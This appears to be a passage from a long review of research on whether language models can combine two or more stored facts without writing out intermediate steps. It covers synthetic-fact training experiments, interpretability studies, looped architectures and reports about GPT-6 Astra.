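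Much smaller models fail even when the prompt supplies the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes what may be the simplest two-hop question. Three sentences give three people's years of birth, three more each state that someone was born in the same year as one of them, and the last asks when one of the second group was born. Models with up to eight billion weights barely beat the one-third success rate of guessing among the three years. The best reached about 50%, and most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. Every position in a seven-sentence prompt is easy to reach, and variations in the wording did not help. The models appear not to have learned the second step reliably. If so, they lack a route that much larger models have acquired.

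### Four and five steps

In September 2026, Subramani compared two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra, on questions he had mostly made up himself. He told them to answer immediately, and the interface he used reported no reasoning tokens on any attempt. The most useful questions form a series that differs only in how each question identifies a city. The model must then find the inventor the city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number.

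| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| As the national capital furthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

The first version takes three steps, and each later version adds another. The last added step requires knowing where Einstein was born, which Astra surely knows. If this step made the question no harder, Astra's accuracy should have stayed at about 62%, but it got only four of 20 attempts (20%) right. The failure looks like a capacity limit on how many steps Astra can chain together.

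Subramani estimates that Astra can handle four or five hops even when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and that Sol can handle two or three. The number of hops is only a rough guide to difficulty. In another question, the model had to name a famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Although this chain is short, Sol never answered correctly, while Astra always did. Astra was also right every time when the question described the grain as the one used to make a country's national drink and identified the country by its flag.

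This informal comparison tested each model 540 times on 24 prompts, mostly by running the same prompt 20 times. Repeating a prompt shows how reliably a model answers that question, but not how well it would answer similar ones. Subramani published no error bars, and warns that the number of hops marked on his charts may be one too low. He also gives no scores for the separate facts, so Sol may have failed some prompts because it didn't know the facts. Still, Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt, and often much better. Subramani suspects this is because Astra is a looped model, which runs some of its layers more than once before producing a token, though Raschka treats the claim that Astra is looped as a rumour.

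### Minutes of unwritten reasoning

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff et al., June 2026) measured how much models can do without a chain of thought on a much wider range of tasks. It tested 14 models on 43 sets of questions, from mathematics and coding to the use of software tools. It estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person typically takes to do a task that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.5's time horizon was about three minutes. Time horizons had doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, although the data were compatible with anything from 167 to 691 days.

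Some of the human times were measured, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the others. In an earlier study limited to mathematics, Redwood Research found a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Opus 4.5, using human times that Opus 4.5 itself had estimated.

Astra is hard to place on this scale because it got nearly everything right on many of the question sets. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its time horizon between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Ward and colleagues had projected about 25 minutes for 2030. The new estimate depends heavily on ten imaginary sets of tasks that would take people between two and 96 hours, all of which the researchers assumed Astra would fail. Without these, the estimate would have been about two and a half hours. A firmer result comes from a lookup task with chains of up to ten links, on which Astra made no errors and GPT-5.5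 got 63% right.

These horizons do not measure access unity, because a task that takes a person ten minutes may not require the model to combine separate facts. They do show that a model has more trouble with chains of facts than its general ability would suggest. Subramani thinks that a person who knew the relevant facts could answer most of the questions Astra sometimes missed, and do so in under two minutes, far less than Astra's estimated horizon. Opus 4.5 could solve half of the mathematics problems that take a good student three and a half minutes, but it could seldom add two recalled numbers and name the matching element.

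## Experiments that control how the facts were learned

Researchers can invent facts and train a model on them to control what the model has seen about them. If Russ, Hay and Showing exist only in the experiment, no earlier text can have linked Russ to Showing. The researchers can also choose whether two facts appear together or separately in the training text, which they cannot do for facts about real people such as Scarlett Johansson.

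Balesni and colleagues posted their study in 2024 as *The Two-Hop Curse* and revised it in 2025 under a more cautious title. They invented 693 sets of names, each with a person, their spouse and the spouse's city of birth. For 450 of the sets, the training data contained the two single facts and the two-hop question, with one answer that wrote out the intermediate step and one that did not. These examples gave the models practice at combining facts. For the other 243 sets, the training data contained only the single facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. They used 30 paraphrases of each fact and question-answer pair, which made 68,580 training examples.

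The four models, which ranged from Llama 3 8B to GPT-4o, recalled the individual facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the 243 test questions when they wrote out the intermediate step, but they performed at chance when they did not. The two models with public weights gave the correct city about the same probability as a city taken from another question, so the wrong answers were not near misses. The researchers also trained the marriages into earlier layers than the birthplaces so that the two lookups could happen in the right order, but this did not help.

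The test of single facts was easy because it used the same questions as the training data. Memorising a text does not always make its facts usable. An earlier part of *Physics of Language Models* describes models that could reproduce invented biographies with over 99% accuracy but could answer almost no questions about a person unless they had practised questions about that person. Varying the wording of the biographies helped. The chain-of-thought results largely remove this worry for Russ and Hay, because the two-hop questions were new and the models could answer them only by producing both facts.

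### Supplying the facts together

Balesni and colleagues also gave Llama 3 8B both facts in the prompt, mixed in random order with the facts from ten other sets. Without training on the invented facts or writing out intermediate steps, the model answered some of the two-hop questions correctly. The form of the question therefore does not explain why accuracy fell to chance when the model had learned the facts in training.

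Models can fail to combine facts even when the facts are in the prompt. *Composition Collapse* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B completed 94% to 97% of chains about where objects are and 73% to 79% of chains about family relationships, but none that required adding numbers. A model that fails on only one kind of chain when the facts are in the prompt probably has trouble with the inference, not with access to the facts.

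Balesni and colleagues then returned to stored facts and changed the training documents so that the marriage and the birthplace always appeared together, in that order. Llama's accuracy on the test questions rose above chance. But they suggest that Llama could have improved without combining the two facts, because a model that reads about Russ, Hay and Showing in one document can learn that "Showing" tends to follow "Russ". This gives it a third stored fact, which links Russ directly to the city.

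The benefit remained when the researchers separated the two facts with details about the couple's height and hobbies. It shrank when facts about three other couples came between them, and with ten couples accuracy fell back to chance. The extra material was in the training documents, and the test question was as short as before, so the material affected what Llama learned rather than how much it had to handle when it answered. The drop in accuracy is therefore not evidence of a capacity limit.

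### One invented fact and one real one

In another condition, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, likes Scala best of all programming languages. They then asked questions about her favourite language, such as who created it. Llama had already learned in its ordinary training that Martin Odersky created Scala. They used 17 sets of about 20 such invented facts and asked 63 kinds of question. The training included no two-hop questions.

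Llama recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out steps, which was clearly above chance. No earlier text mentioned Nadia, so Llama must have combined two separately learned facts at least some of the time.

Llama still did much worse than its knowledge of the single facts would allow. It missed 1% of the invented facts and 35% of the real ones, so it had both facts for at least 64% of the questions, however the misses overlapped. It therefore failed on at least 44% of the questions despite having both facts, which is about two thirds of the cases where it had them. If some of its correct answers were lucky guesses, the true shortfall is larger.

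The 20% is an average, and accuracy varied a lot between kinds of question. If Llama had combined every kind of pair about a third of the time, a shortage of layers would be a natural explanation. Large differences between subjects suggest instead that it had learned routes for some kinds of fact and not others, as GPT-4o may have done for countries and years. But these differences could also arise if some facts take more layers to recall.

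The comparison with Russ and Hay is also imperfect. Each model in the mixed condition learned about 20 invented facts, whereas the models in the main experiment learned 1,386. The main experiment also used single-token names, some of which were ordinary words, such as Just, View and Walking, that a model already associates with other things. Preliminary tests ruled out the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases as explanations, but the number of facts and the odd names could still have contributed.

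### Does this resemble partial unity?

Models can combine an invented fact with a real one, but apparently not with another invented one. This looks like partial unity, where two invented facts are each unified with a real fact but not with each other.

But in every mixed question, the invented fact came first. The model had to go from Nadia to Scala, and then from Scala to Odersky. When both facts were invented, one of them had to be the second step. So the results may only mean that a newly taught fact can be used as the first step in a chain but not as a later one. This would limit where in a chain a fact can be used, without dividing facts into groups that can and cannot combine.

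Zhang and colleagues found the same restriction in models they trained from scratch on 40,000 made-up facts. The two-hop training examples used 95% of these facts, and the models saw the other 5% only individually. After long training, a model could use one of these individual facts as the first step of a new question if the second fact had appeared in the two-hop examples, but it remained near chance whenever the second fact was one of the 5%. Writers presumably mention the creator of a programming language in many indirect ways, so training may have included two-hop uses of facts about Scala but not of Hay's birthplace.

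A better test of partial unity would use a question that doesn't require recalling one fact before the other. Suppose a model learns, in separate documents, that Scala is Nadia's favourite language and that it is also Omar's. If the model can say who created Nadia's favourite language and who created Omar's, each invented fact is unified with the real fact that Martin Odersky created Scala. If it still can't say whether Nadia and Omar have the same favourite, the three facts show partial unity of access. A bottleneck can also produce that pattern, but two facts this small should not exceed its capacity.

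### People who never appear in combined contexts

Neither the 243 test sets in Balesni and colleagues' experiment nor the 5% of facts in Zhang and colleagues' were part of any two-hop example in training. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of this exclusion directly in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, as well as a friend and an enemy.

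The researchers divided the people into two halves and chose each person's friend and enemy from that person's own half. The model read ordinary biographies of everyone, in five wordings, but only people in one half, the exposed half, also appeared in text that combined two facts. The researchers then trained the model to answer questions about three quarters of the exposed people and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the unexposed half.

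They tried nine ways of adding to the training text. Some additions named the friend ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford"), and others did not ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford"). Some were sentences like these, and others were database-style records. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly with no additions and with four of the nine.

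| Added text about exposed people | Exposed, single facts | Exposed, two-hop | Unexposed, single facts | Unexposed, two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 1 | 97 | 1 |
| Sentences that name the friend | 96 | 2 | 89 | 2 |
| Sentences that leave the friend unnamed | 83 | 54 | 75 | 1 |
| Records that leave the friend unnamed | 96 | 71 | 40 | 1 |
| Sentences and records, both named and unnamed | 99 | 76 | 82 | 1 |

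None of the nine additions helped with unexposed people, and a model with a Llama-style design gave the same result. In some conditions the model also lost many single facts about these people, because the added text reduced the share of ordinary biographies in the training mix. But even when the model knew both facts, it got essentially none of the two-hop questions right, so the lost facts do not explain the failure.

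The success with exposed people is harder to interpret. A sentence such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" states the answer to a two-hop question without naming the friend, and the researchers drew these sentences from the exposed half, which included the people in the test. They kept these people's questions out of the later training, but the model may already have read the answers and remembered them.

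Karmim and colleagues also found that, in the best condition, the model answered 76% of all two-hop questions but only 60% of those for which it got both single facts right. If both figures describe the same runs, the model did better when it lacked at least one of the facts, which would be very strange if it were combining the two. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1% to 2%, even for exposed people. They conclude that the added text taught the model associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

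Sentences that named the friend put both facts side by side, much as Balesni and colleagues' shared documents did. On their own, these sentences left accuracy at 2%. Presenting two facts together in training is therefore not always enough for a model to combine them. Why it was enough for Llama is hard to say, since Llama is far larger and had already been trained on a lot of ordinary text.

Karmim and colleagues argue that exposure to combined contexts in the initial training is necessary for latent composition. This is too strong as a general claim, because Llama could answer some questions about Nadia, who never appeared in a combined context. The claim is more plausible for the second fact in the chain. Their experiment could not test the two steps separately, because every unexposed person's friend was also unexposed.

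They also deny that limited capacity explains the failure, because GPT-2 models with 124, 354 and 774 million weights all scored 1% on two-hop questions about unexposed people. Zhang and colleagues' results support this. Their eight-layer model answered new two-hop questions perfectly when both facts had been part of the two-hop training, so it evidently had enough layers for questions of this form but no way to combine the other facts.

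### What each extra step costs

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how much training a model needs to combine longer chains of facts. They trained the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, on facts about 500 people linked by 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". They also trained it on questions that chained two, three or four of these relations. Every person and relation in the test had appeared in training, but the combinations were new.

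The model answered 99.9% of new two-hop questions correctly after training on 20,000 of them. With the same number of three-hop or four-hop questions, its accuracy was 2.5% and 2.0%, respectively. The next table shows the smallest training sets that raised accuracy above 80% and the number of possible questions in this world.

| Steps | Training questions | Possible questions | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
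| 2 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 200,000 | 800,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 16,000,000 | 12.5% |

Accuracy rose abruptly, from 6.3% with a million four-hop questions to 100% with two million. In a smaller world with 10 relations, the number of questions needed grew fivefold from two hops to three and fourfold from three to four. Yao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, but each world provides only three data points, and they did not look for the smallest number of two-hop questions that would have been enough.

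They attribute the need for more questions to the number of possible combinations of relations, not to the number of facts in a chain. When they fixed the first two relations in the four-hop questions, so that only the last two varied, the original 20,000 questions were enough. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, with those relations fixed, each starting person always leads to the same person two steps later. A model could memorise that link and treat the question as three-hop or even two-hop.

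The order of training gives a clearer result. When the model practised two-hop questions first, then added three-hop and finally four-hop ones, it needed only 100,000 four-hop questions instead of two million. Mixing the easier questions in from the start helped much less. The model had the same 12 layers either way, so it already had the capacity for four steps. Its failures with less data are consistent with not having learned a route through the four facts, which it could learn from fewer four-hop questions by extending a shorter route.

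The number of layers is where a capacity limit fits best. In the trained model, the lookups took place one after another in successively deeper layers, so a longer chain should need more of them. Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound for the worst case, assuming that the pattern of attention does not depend on the person the question starts from:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here L is the number of layers, k is the number of steps, p is the number of bits used to store each number, d is the length of the list of numbers at each token, and H is the number of attention heads (parallel attention operations) per layer. With everything else fixed, the bound on the number of layers grows linearly with the length of the chain.

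For models of a realistic size, however, the bound is extremely weak. The smallest GPT-2 has lists of 768 numbers and 12 heads. With 16-bit numbers, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the formula would require a second layer only for chains of more than about 1.2 million steps. In practice, the argument for linear growth depends on the observed order of the lookups.

A 12-layer model can learn to take four steps, while much larger models often fail at two or three, so the number of layers alone cannot explain the difference. Recalling one of the many facts in ordinary text may take more layers than recalling one of a few thousand, but the small model also had extensive practice at exactly these combinations.

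### The same computation with a different route

Zhang and colleagues separated capacity from routes by replacing their eight-layer network with a looped model that ran the same four layers twice. Text still passed through eight layers, but the model had fewer weights to store facts in. The standard model had been near chance on questions whose second fact had never been part of a two-hop example. The looped model got 97% of these questions right, and 84% of those where neither fact had been part of one. On natural-language questions built from a public database, it scored 79% and 66% in the same two conditions.

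The looped model had no more computation than the standard one, so a shortage of computation cannot have caused the original failure. The usual explanation is that a standard model performs the second step in later layers, which would need their own copy of the fact, whereas a looped model can use the same copy for both steps. Whether this makes the standard model's earlier and later layers separate users, and so amounts to a partition, depends on what happens inside the network.

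Looping does not always enable a model to combine facts. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained a simple looped model with two combined examples for each fact, compared with about seven in Zhang and colleagues' data. It answered at most 1.2% of two-hop questions about entities that had never served as a bridge. It stayed below 32% even for entities that had, so it had barely learned to combine facts. The models that learned about Russ and Hay were trained on even fewer combined examples, with only one for every two single facts in the training sets that included any.

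Zhang and Chen then redesigned the looped model so that it passes the bridge entity to the second loop in the form in which it normally reads names. Two of the three versions answered almost all the questions about new bridge entities when trained to predict only the answers. When trained to predict every token, as language models are, the best version reached an average of 78% but fell to 49% with more training.

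During this decline, the model still answered all the single-fact questions about these entities and usually still identified the bridge entity, but it partly lost its earlier ability to use pairs of facts together. Neither the load nor the number of layers had changed, so this is a clear case in which a model gained a route for combining facts and then partly lost it, independently of its capacity.

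### What carries over to ordinary models

Invented facts are most useful for showing that a model can do something. Llama's answers about Nadia are better evidence of latent composition than correct answers about celebrities, because Llama could not have memorized the answers about Nadia or reached them through a familiar association.

Failures are less informative, because they may reflect how researchers taught the facts. A well-known fact appears in many contexts in a model's training data, but these models learned Hay's birthplace from 30 phrasings of the same question. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 could usually add two real-world numbers from memory, so the results for Russ and Hay cannot reflect a general inability to use two stored facts together.

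Good recall also does not guarantee that a model can use a fact in other ways. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, which support further generalisation, from inert facts, which the model can recall but which do not support generalisation in a given task. The study concerns rough statistical inferences, not two-hop questions, but a similar difference could explain why two facts that a model recalls equally well are not equally useful in a chain. The problem would then not be limited to invented facts.

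Training a model from scratch avoids the difference between facts learned in initial training and facts added later, but the models in these experiments are small and trained only on facts about an artificial world. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether long natural documents, which often mention related facts together, could replace explicit training in combining them. If they can, large models should be able to combine the kinds of facts that people often discuss together, but not other kinds. Researchers could test this on a model with public training text, such as OLMo, by checking whether its success on two-hop questions depends on how often that text combines the second fact with others.

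## Studies of what happens inside the model

A model may give a wrong answer about Russ's spouse because it failed to identify Hay, identified Hay too late, or identified Hay in time but could not use the name. To tell these apart, researchers examine the model's internal states. An internal state is the list of numbers that the model computes at one token after one layer.

### Reading, swapping and blocking

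The simplest way to read an internal state is the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and applies the model's final output step directly to the state to see which words score highest. It can miss information in early layers, which might not represent a name in a form the output step can decode. Patchscopes avoids this problem by copying the state into a second prompt, where it replaces a placeholder that follows a few example descriptions ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East"). If the state came from the words "the performer of Imagine" and the model then describes John Lennon, the state contained enough information to identify him.

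Reading a model's internal state shows what information it contains, but the model may not use that information. To test whether it does, researchers can replace the state with one from another run and see whether the answer changes as expected. They can also block one token from attending to another in certain layers. If the answer then changes, the model probably needed information that passed along that path.

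The difference matters for access unity because a name that a researcher can read from a model's internal state may not be accessible in Bayne and Chalmers's sense. The model may be unable to report the name or reason from it.

### A bridge entity that arrives too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used these methods on six models with public weights. They built 82,020 two-hop prompts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. For each model, they discarded prompts like this one if the model could still complete them with the song or the word "performer" missing. They then compared the prompts that the model completed correctly with those it got wrong even though it could state both facts separately.

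When the models succeeded, the steps usually came in the expected order. Lennon became readable at the word "Imagine" in the early layers, information passed to the last word of the prompt in the middle layers, and Ono became readable there in later layers. The failures often began the same way. The bridge entity (Lennon in this example) was readable in 41% to 78% of the failures, depending on the model, compared with 46% to 75% of the successes.

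Biran and colleagues' explanation is that the model sometimes identifies Lennon only after the layers that hold the fact about his marriage. To test this, they recorded an internal state from a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the state at an earlier layer, a method they call back-patching. If the state already identifies Lennon, the layers that hold the fact about his marriage can then use it to look up his spouse.

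The table gives the average layer at which the bridge entity first became readable, and the share of failures that back-patching corrected. The last two columns are for states taken from the end of the first hop ("Imagine") and from the last word.

| Model | Layers | Bridge readable, correct answers | Bridge readable, failures | Rescued at first hop | Rescued at last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
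| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

These figures only partly support the late-bridge account. The delay is clear in Llama 3 8B, but in two models the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in failures than in successes. One of them, Pythia 6.9B, also had the highest rescue rate. The figures are averages, so the bridge may still have appeared late on some questions, but back-patching evidently helped in models where it was not unusually late on average.

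The standard for counting a rescue was also lenient. Biran and colleagues counted a failure as rescued if any combination of a later and an earlier layer produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such combinations, and some may have succeeded by luck. The researchers accept that back-patching is not a practical way to answer questions, since nobody knows in advance which combination will work.

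Even a genuine rescue has two possible explanations, and Biran and colleagues mention both. The model may have run out of layers, which is a capacity limit, and back-patching gives it more layers in which to finish. Alternatively, the model may have had to rely on whatever facts the upper layers hold, which is not a capacity limit, and back-patching returns the name to layers that hold other facts.

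In 33% to 65% of the failures, the right answer could be read with Patchscopes at the last word, although the model went on to write something else. Some of these readings may be accidental matches, because the researchers inserted each state at every layer and sampled three continuations each time. Where the reading is correct, the model had apparently completed both steps and combined the facts, but then failed to give the result.

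### Texas, between Dallas and Austin

The second step is clearer in a case where the model succeeds. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They built a simplified copy of the model out of 30 million features, units that often respond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. In this copy, the features for Dallas activated those for Texas. The features for Texas and for "capital" then together promoted the answer, Austin.

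The researchers checked this by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that prepare the model to output a capital, it completed the sentence with something that was not a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model output "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned only Dallas, so the model must have looked up the capital using its internal representation of a state.

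The swap also shows that the second step works for California as well as Texas, so it is not tied to one pair of facts. When the researchers inserted places that are not US states, they sometimes had to intervene more strongly to change the answer. They suggest that such places may fit less naturally into this circuit. A circuit that combines facts can therefore work for many pairs, but more easily for some than for others.

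The model also had a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two steps. Yang and colleagues tried to exclude questions that a model could answer by association, but here the model used both association and composition to produce a single answer. A correct answer without written steps may therefore result partly from both.

Lindsey and colleagues present their examples as proof that such mechanisms exist, and do not claim to know how common they are. Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. Texts often mention cities, states and capitals together, so one would expect a model to have learned to combine these two facts.

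### An answer that appears before the bridge

In both accounts so far, the model finds the bridge entity first and then the answer. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the group that wrote *Lost in the Middle*) dispute that the steps of a question line up with successive layers. They applied Patchscopes to Llama 3 8B and the older GPT-J, using questions with two, three or four steps. They looked first at questions where the model knew every separate fact and answered correctly.

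The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. The bridge entity is the first one in the chain. It is read at the name that the question starts from, and the final answer at the question's last token. The last column covers only questions for which both were readable.

| Steps | Bridge first readable (average layer) | Answer first readable (average layer) | Answer readable before the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
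| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

On two-step questions, the bridge entity became readable before the answer on average, as Biran and colleagues found, but the order was reversed in more than a third of individual cases. On four-step questions, the answer usually became readable before the first bridge entity. In GPT-J, however, the first bridge entity still became readable about four layers before the answer on average.

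Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers retrieve many related facts at once, including possible answers, and that attention in deeper layers selects among them. The wording of a question could make the last fact in a chain prominent before the model has worked through the middle ones.

However, an answer can be readable early because it is a good guess. For example, a question about a country's official language makes "English" likely before the model has identified any country. Because common names could produce false matches, the researchers repeated the analysis after removing the 90% of continuations that least resembled the question. The reversal on four-step questions remained in Llama 3 8B. But a good guess would often resemble the question, so it could pass this filter.

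Their own test of whether the models use what their internal states contain also limits what we can conclude from the reversal. They took internal states from a run in which they had added noise to the starting name, and inserted them one at a time into a normal run. In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers at the end of the question lowered the probability of the right answer more than disturbing them at the starting name did. Disturbing the early layers at the end of the question had a much weaker effect in Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 8B, the stronger model and the one with the clear reversal, therefore seems to depend less on what its early layers contain at that position. Its answers may still come mainly through the bridge entity.

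Liu and colleagues also examined questions that the models got wrong despite knowing each fact. Facts from later in the chain were less readable than when the models answered correctly. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model can recall a fact when asked for it directly but not while processing a longer question. This resembles the case of Jack, who could not get from an apartment number to his neighbour's name. If the second fact never becomes available when the model is asked the joint question, the model does not have two accessible facts that it fails to combine.

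They interpret back-patching in the same way, as a boost to weak recall in the early layers. Their account and the late-bridge account both predict that back-patching will help, so the rescue rates are not evidence for one over the other.

### Where a second fact has to be familiar

Zhang and colleagues trained a small, eight-layer model only on invented facts, which allows a cleaner test. The facts cover 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each question consists of an entity and two relations, like "Russ, spouse, birthplace". A fact is familiar here if the model practised it in two-hop questions, and unfamiliar if the model saw it only by itself. Each of the two facts in a new question can be familiar or unfamiliar, which gives four kinds.

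| First fact | Second fact | Standard model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 100% |
| Unfamiliar | Familiar | Over 80% |
| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Almost 0% |
| Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | Almost 0% |

The eight-layer model first memorised its training questions, and at that point the logit lens showed the answer emerging before any clear bridge entity. This suggests another possible explanation for Liu and colleagues' reversals, since a large model may also have memorised some of its answers whole. With more training, the eight-layer model began to answer new questions about two familiar facts. Much later, it also began to answer questions whose first fact was unfamiliar. By then the order was regular, with the bridge entity readable by layer 5 and the answer beginning to emerge from layer 6.

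Zhang and colleagues next tested whether the model represents an entity in the same way regardless of which fact leads to it. Suppose Hay is both Russ's spouse and Lee's neighbour. They took a question about the birthplace of Russ's spouse, replaced the model's state at layer 5 with the state it produces for Lee's neighbour, and checked whether the model still gave Hay's birthplace. Early in training, the swap usually led to a wrong answer. Swaps using states from familiar facts began to work at about the time the model began to answer new questions about two familiar facts. Swaps using states from unfamiliar facts began to work as the model improved on questions with an unfamiliar first fact. Accuracy fell when the researchers replaced the state with noise, so the model was not ignoring it.

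The model therefore formed a usable representation of Hay from an unfamiliar first fact. The failure had to be in the second step, and two further tests located it.

One test checked whether the upper layers only convert an existing answer into an output. If so, a fixed linear formula should predict the final state from the state at layer 5. The formula was almost perfect for single facts but much less accurate for two-hop questions, which suggests that the upper layers still had to combine information.

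The other test blocked attention in three layers at a time. When the model answered a question about a single fact, such as Hay's birthplace, blocking attention from the token for "birthplace" to the token for "Hay" badly hurt performance in the lower layers but had little effect in layers 6 to 8. On two-hop questions, by contrast, blocking attention from the second relation to the first had little effect in the lower layers but reduced accuracy almost to zero in layers 6 to 8.

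These results fit together. When the model learns Hay's birthplace as a single fact, the lower layers do the lookup and the upper layers learn only to output the result. A two-hop question requires the upper layers to do a lookup themselves, starting from an internal state instead of the word "Hay". Practice with two-hop questions trains them to do this for familiar facts but not for unfamiliar ones.

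### Giving the upper layers the missing facts

If this diagnosis is right, further training on two-hop questions should not be needed to repair the model. Zhang and colleagues took the layer 5 states that represent entities and relations, paired them to match the unfamiliar facts, and fed the pairs directly into layer 6. They trained layers 6 to 8 to produce the right answers, alternating this with ordinary training so that the model would not lose its other abilities. After 7,750 steps (standard training ran for 3.5 million), accuracy on questions with an unfamiliar second fact had risen substantially.

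The repair supports the diagnosis, but it does not show that the upper layers acquired a general ability to use whatever facts the lower layers store. The researchers trained the upper layers on every unfamiliar fact in the form those layers would need, which in effect gave them a second copy of each fact.

A second copy of the facts is not always enough. In another variant, Zhang and colleagues trained the upper four layers on all the single facts, using the standard lists of numbers that represent words at the model's input. The model then answered nearly all questions with a familiar first fact and an unfamiliar second one. But its accuracy dropped to about 6% when only the first fact was unfamiliar, and to about 4% when both were. When they trained the two halves of the network separately on the facts, these figures recovered to 25% and 15%. The upper layers need the second fact, and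 they also need to receive the bridge entity in a form they can use to look up that fact.

A looped model runs the same layers twice, so both passes draw on the same stored facts. Sharing weights is also meant to push the model to represent an entity the same way in each pass. Zhang and colleagues compared the internal state for the bridge entity at layer 5 with the state that the entity's own name produces at layer 1. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was 0.81 in the looped model and about 0 in the standard one.

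Capacity still mattered in looped models. A looped model with only four layers, two of them used twice, answered about 10% of questions correctly when both facts were unfamiliar, and deeper looped models did better. Similar differences may also explain why the paper reports 84% accuracy on such questions for the eight-layer looped model in one place and about 60% in another.

### A bridge that is fully readable and still unusable

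A looped model can also fail to combine facts when it has learned each of them. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, made the test harder by inventing two groups of 500 entities with no facts linking one group to the other. The model learned the single facts about both groups, but it practised two-hop questions only about the first. Zhang and colleagues had withheld facts scattered through a single world, so the bridge entity in a withheld fact could still have served as a bridge in many practice questions, whereas no entity in Fu and colleagues' second group had ever been a bridge in practice.

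An ordinary looped model answered 71.1% of new two-hop questions about the first group and 8.3% about the second. Yet when the researchers read the model's state after the first pass, it gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1 in both groups. The model had in effect identified Hay, and its second pass used the same weights with which it could recall Hay's birthplace when a question named Hay.

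The state after the first pass had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the list of numbers that represents the bridge entity's name at the model's input, and slightly less in the second group. The second pass therefore had to work from an unusual form of the name instead of the standard form the model normally reads.

Fu and colleagues tested this without retraining. Between the two passes, they took the name the model ranked highest and mixed that name's standard representation into the state. When the standard representation made up a tenth of the mixture, accuracy on the second group rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. When it made up about half, accuracy was close to 100% on both groups.

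The intervention added no facts, layers or weights, and it inserted a name that the model had already found. A shortage of computation or stored knowledge therefore cannot explain the failures it fixed. The result also suggests that chain of thought works so well partly because writing "Hay" replaces an internal state with an ordinary word, in the form the model learned its facts from.

DiscoLoop, the design that gives the paper its title, builds this step into the model. Each pass gives the next one both the internal state and a blend of the standard representations of the words that state most strongly suggests. The model was almost perfect on both groups. When the facts were written as English sentences, it correctly answered nearly all questions about the first group and about 95% of those about the second. Zhang and Chen's redesigned looped models used a similar idea.

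The benefit for ordinary language models is much less certain. Fu and colleagues trained three looped models with 440 million weights on general text. Their design averaged 50.5 across seven standard tests, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary looped model. These tests do not isolate latent composition, so the small gain is weak evidence that the model combined more facts.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

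Looping attracted wider attention in September 2026, shortly before OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. The technology publication *The Information* reported that Astra used it. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, repeated this as fact and wrote that part of the network was looped.

OpenAI's response nearly confirmed the report. According to Kahn, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues replied that the company had limited its use of looping so that people could still read the model's reasoning. This implies that Astra uses some looping. But Pachocki put off giving details of the architecture, so it remained unclear which layers repeat and how often. He also wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's present models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A model could reach twice GPT-4's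 depth by looping or by having more layers.

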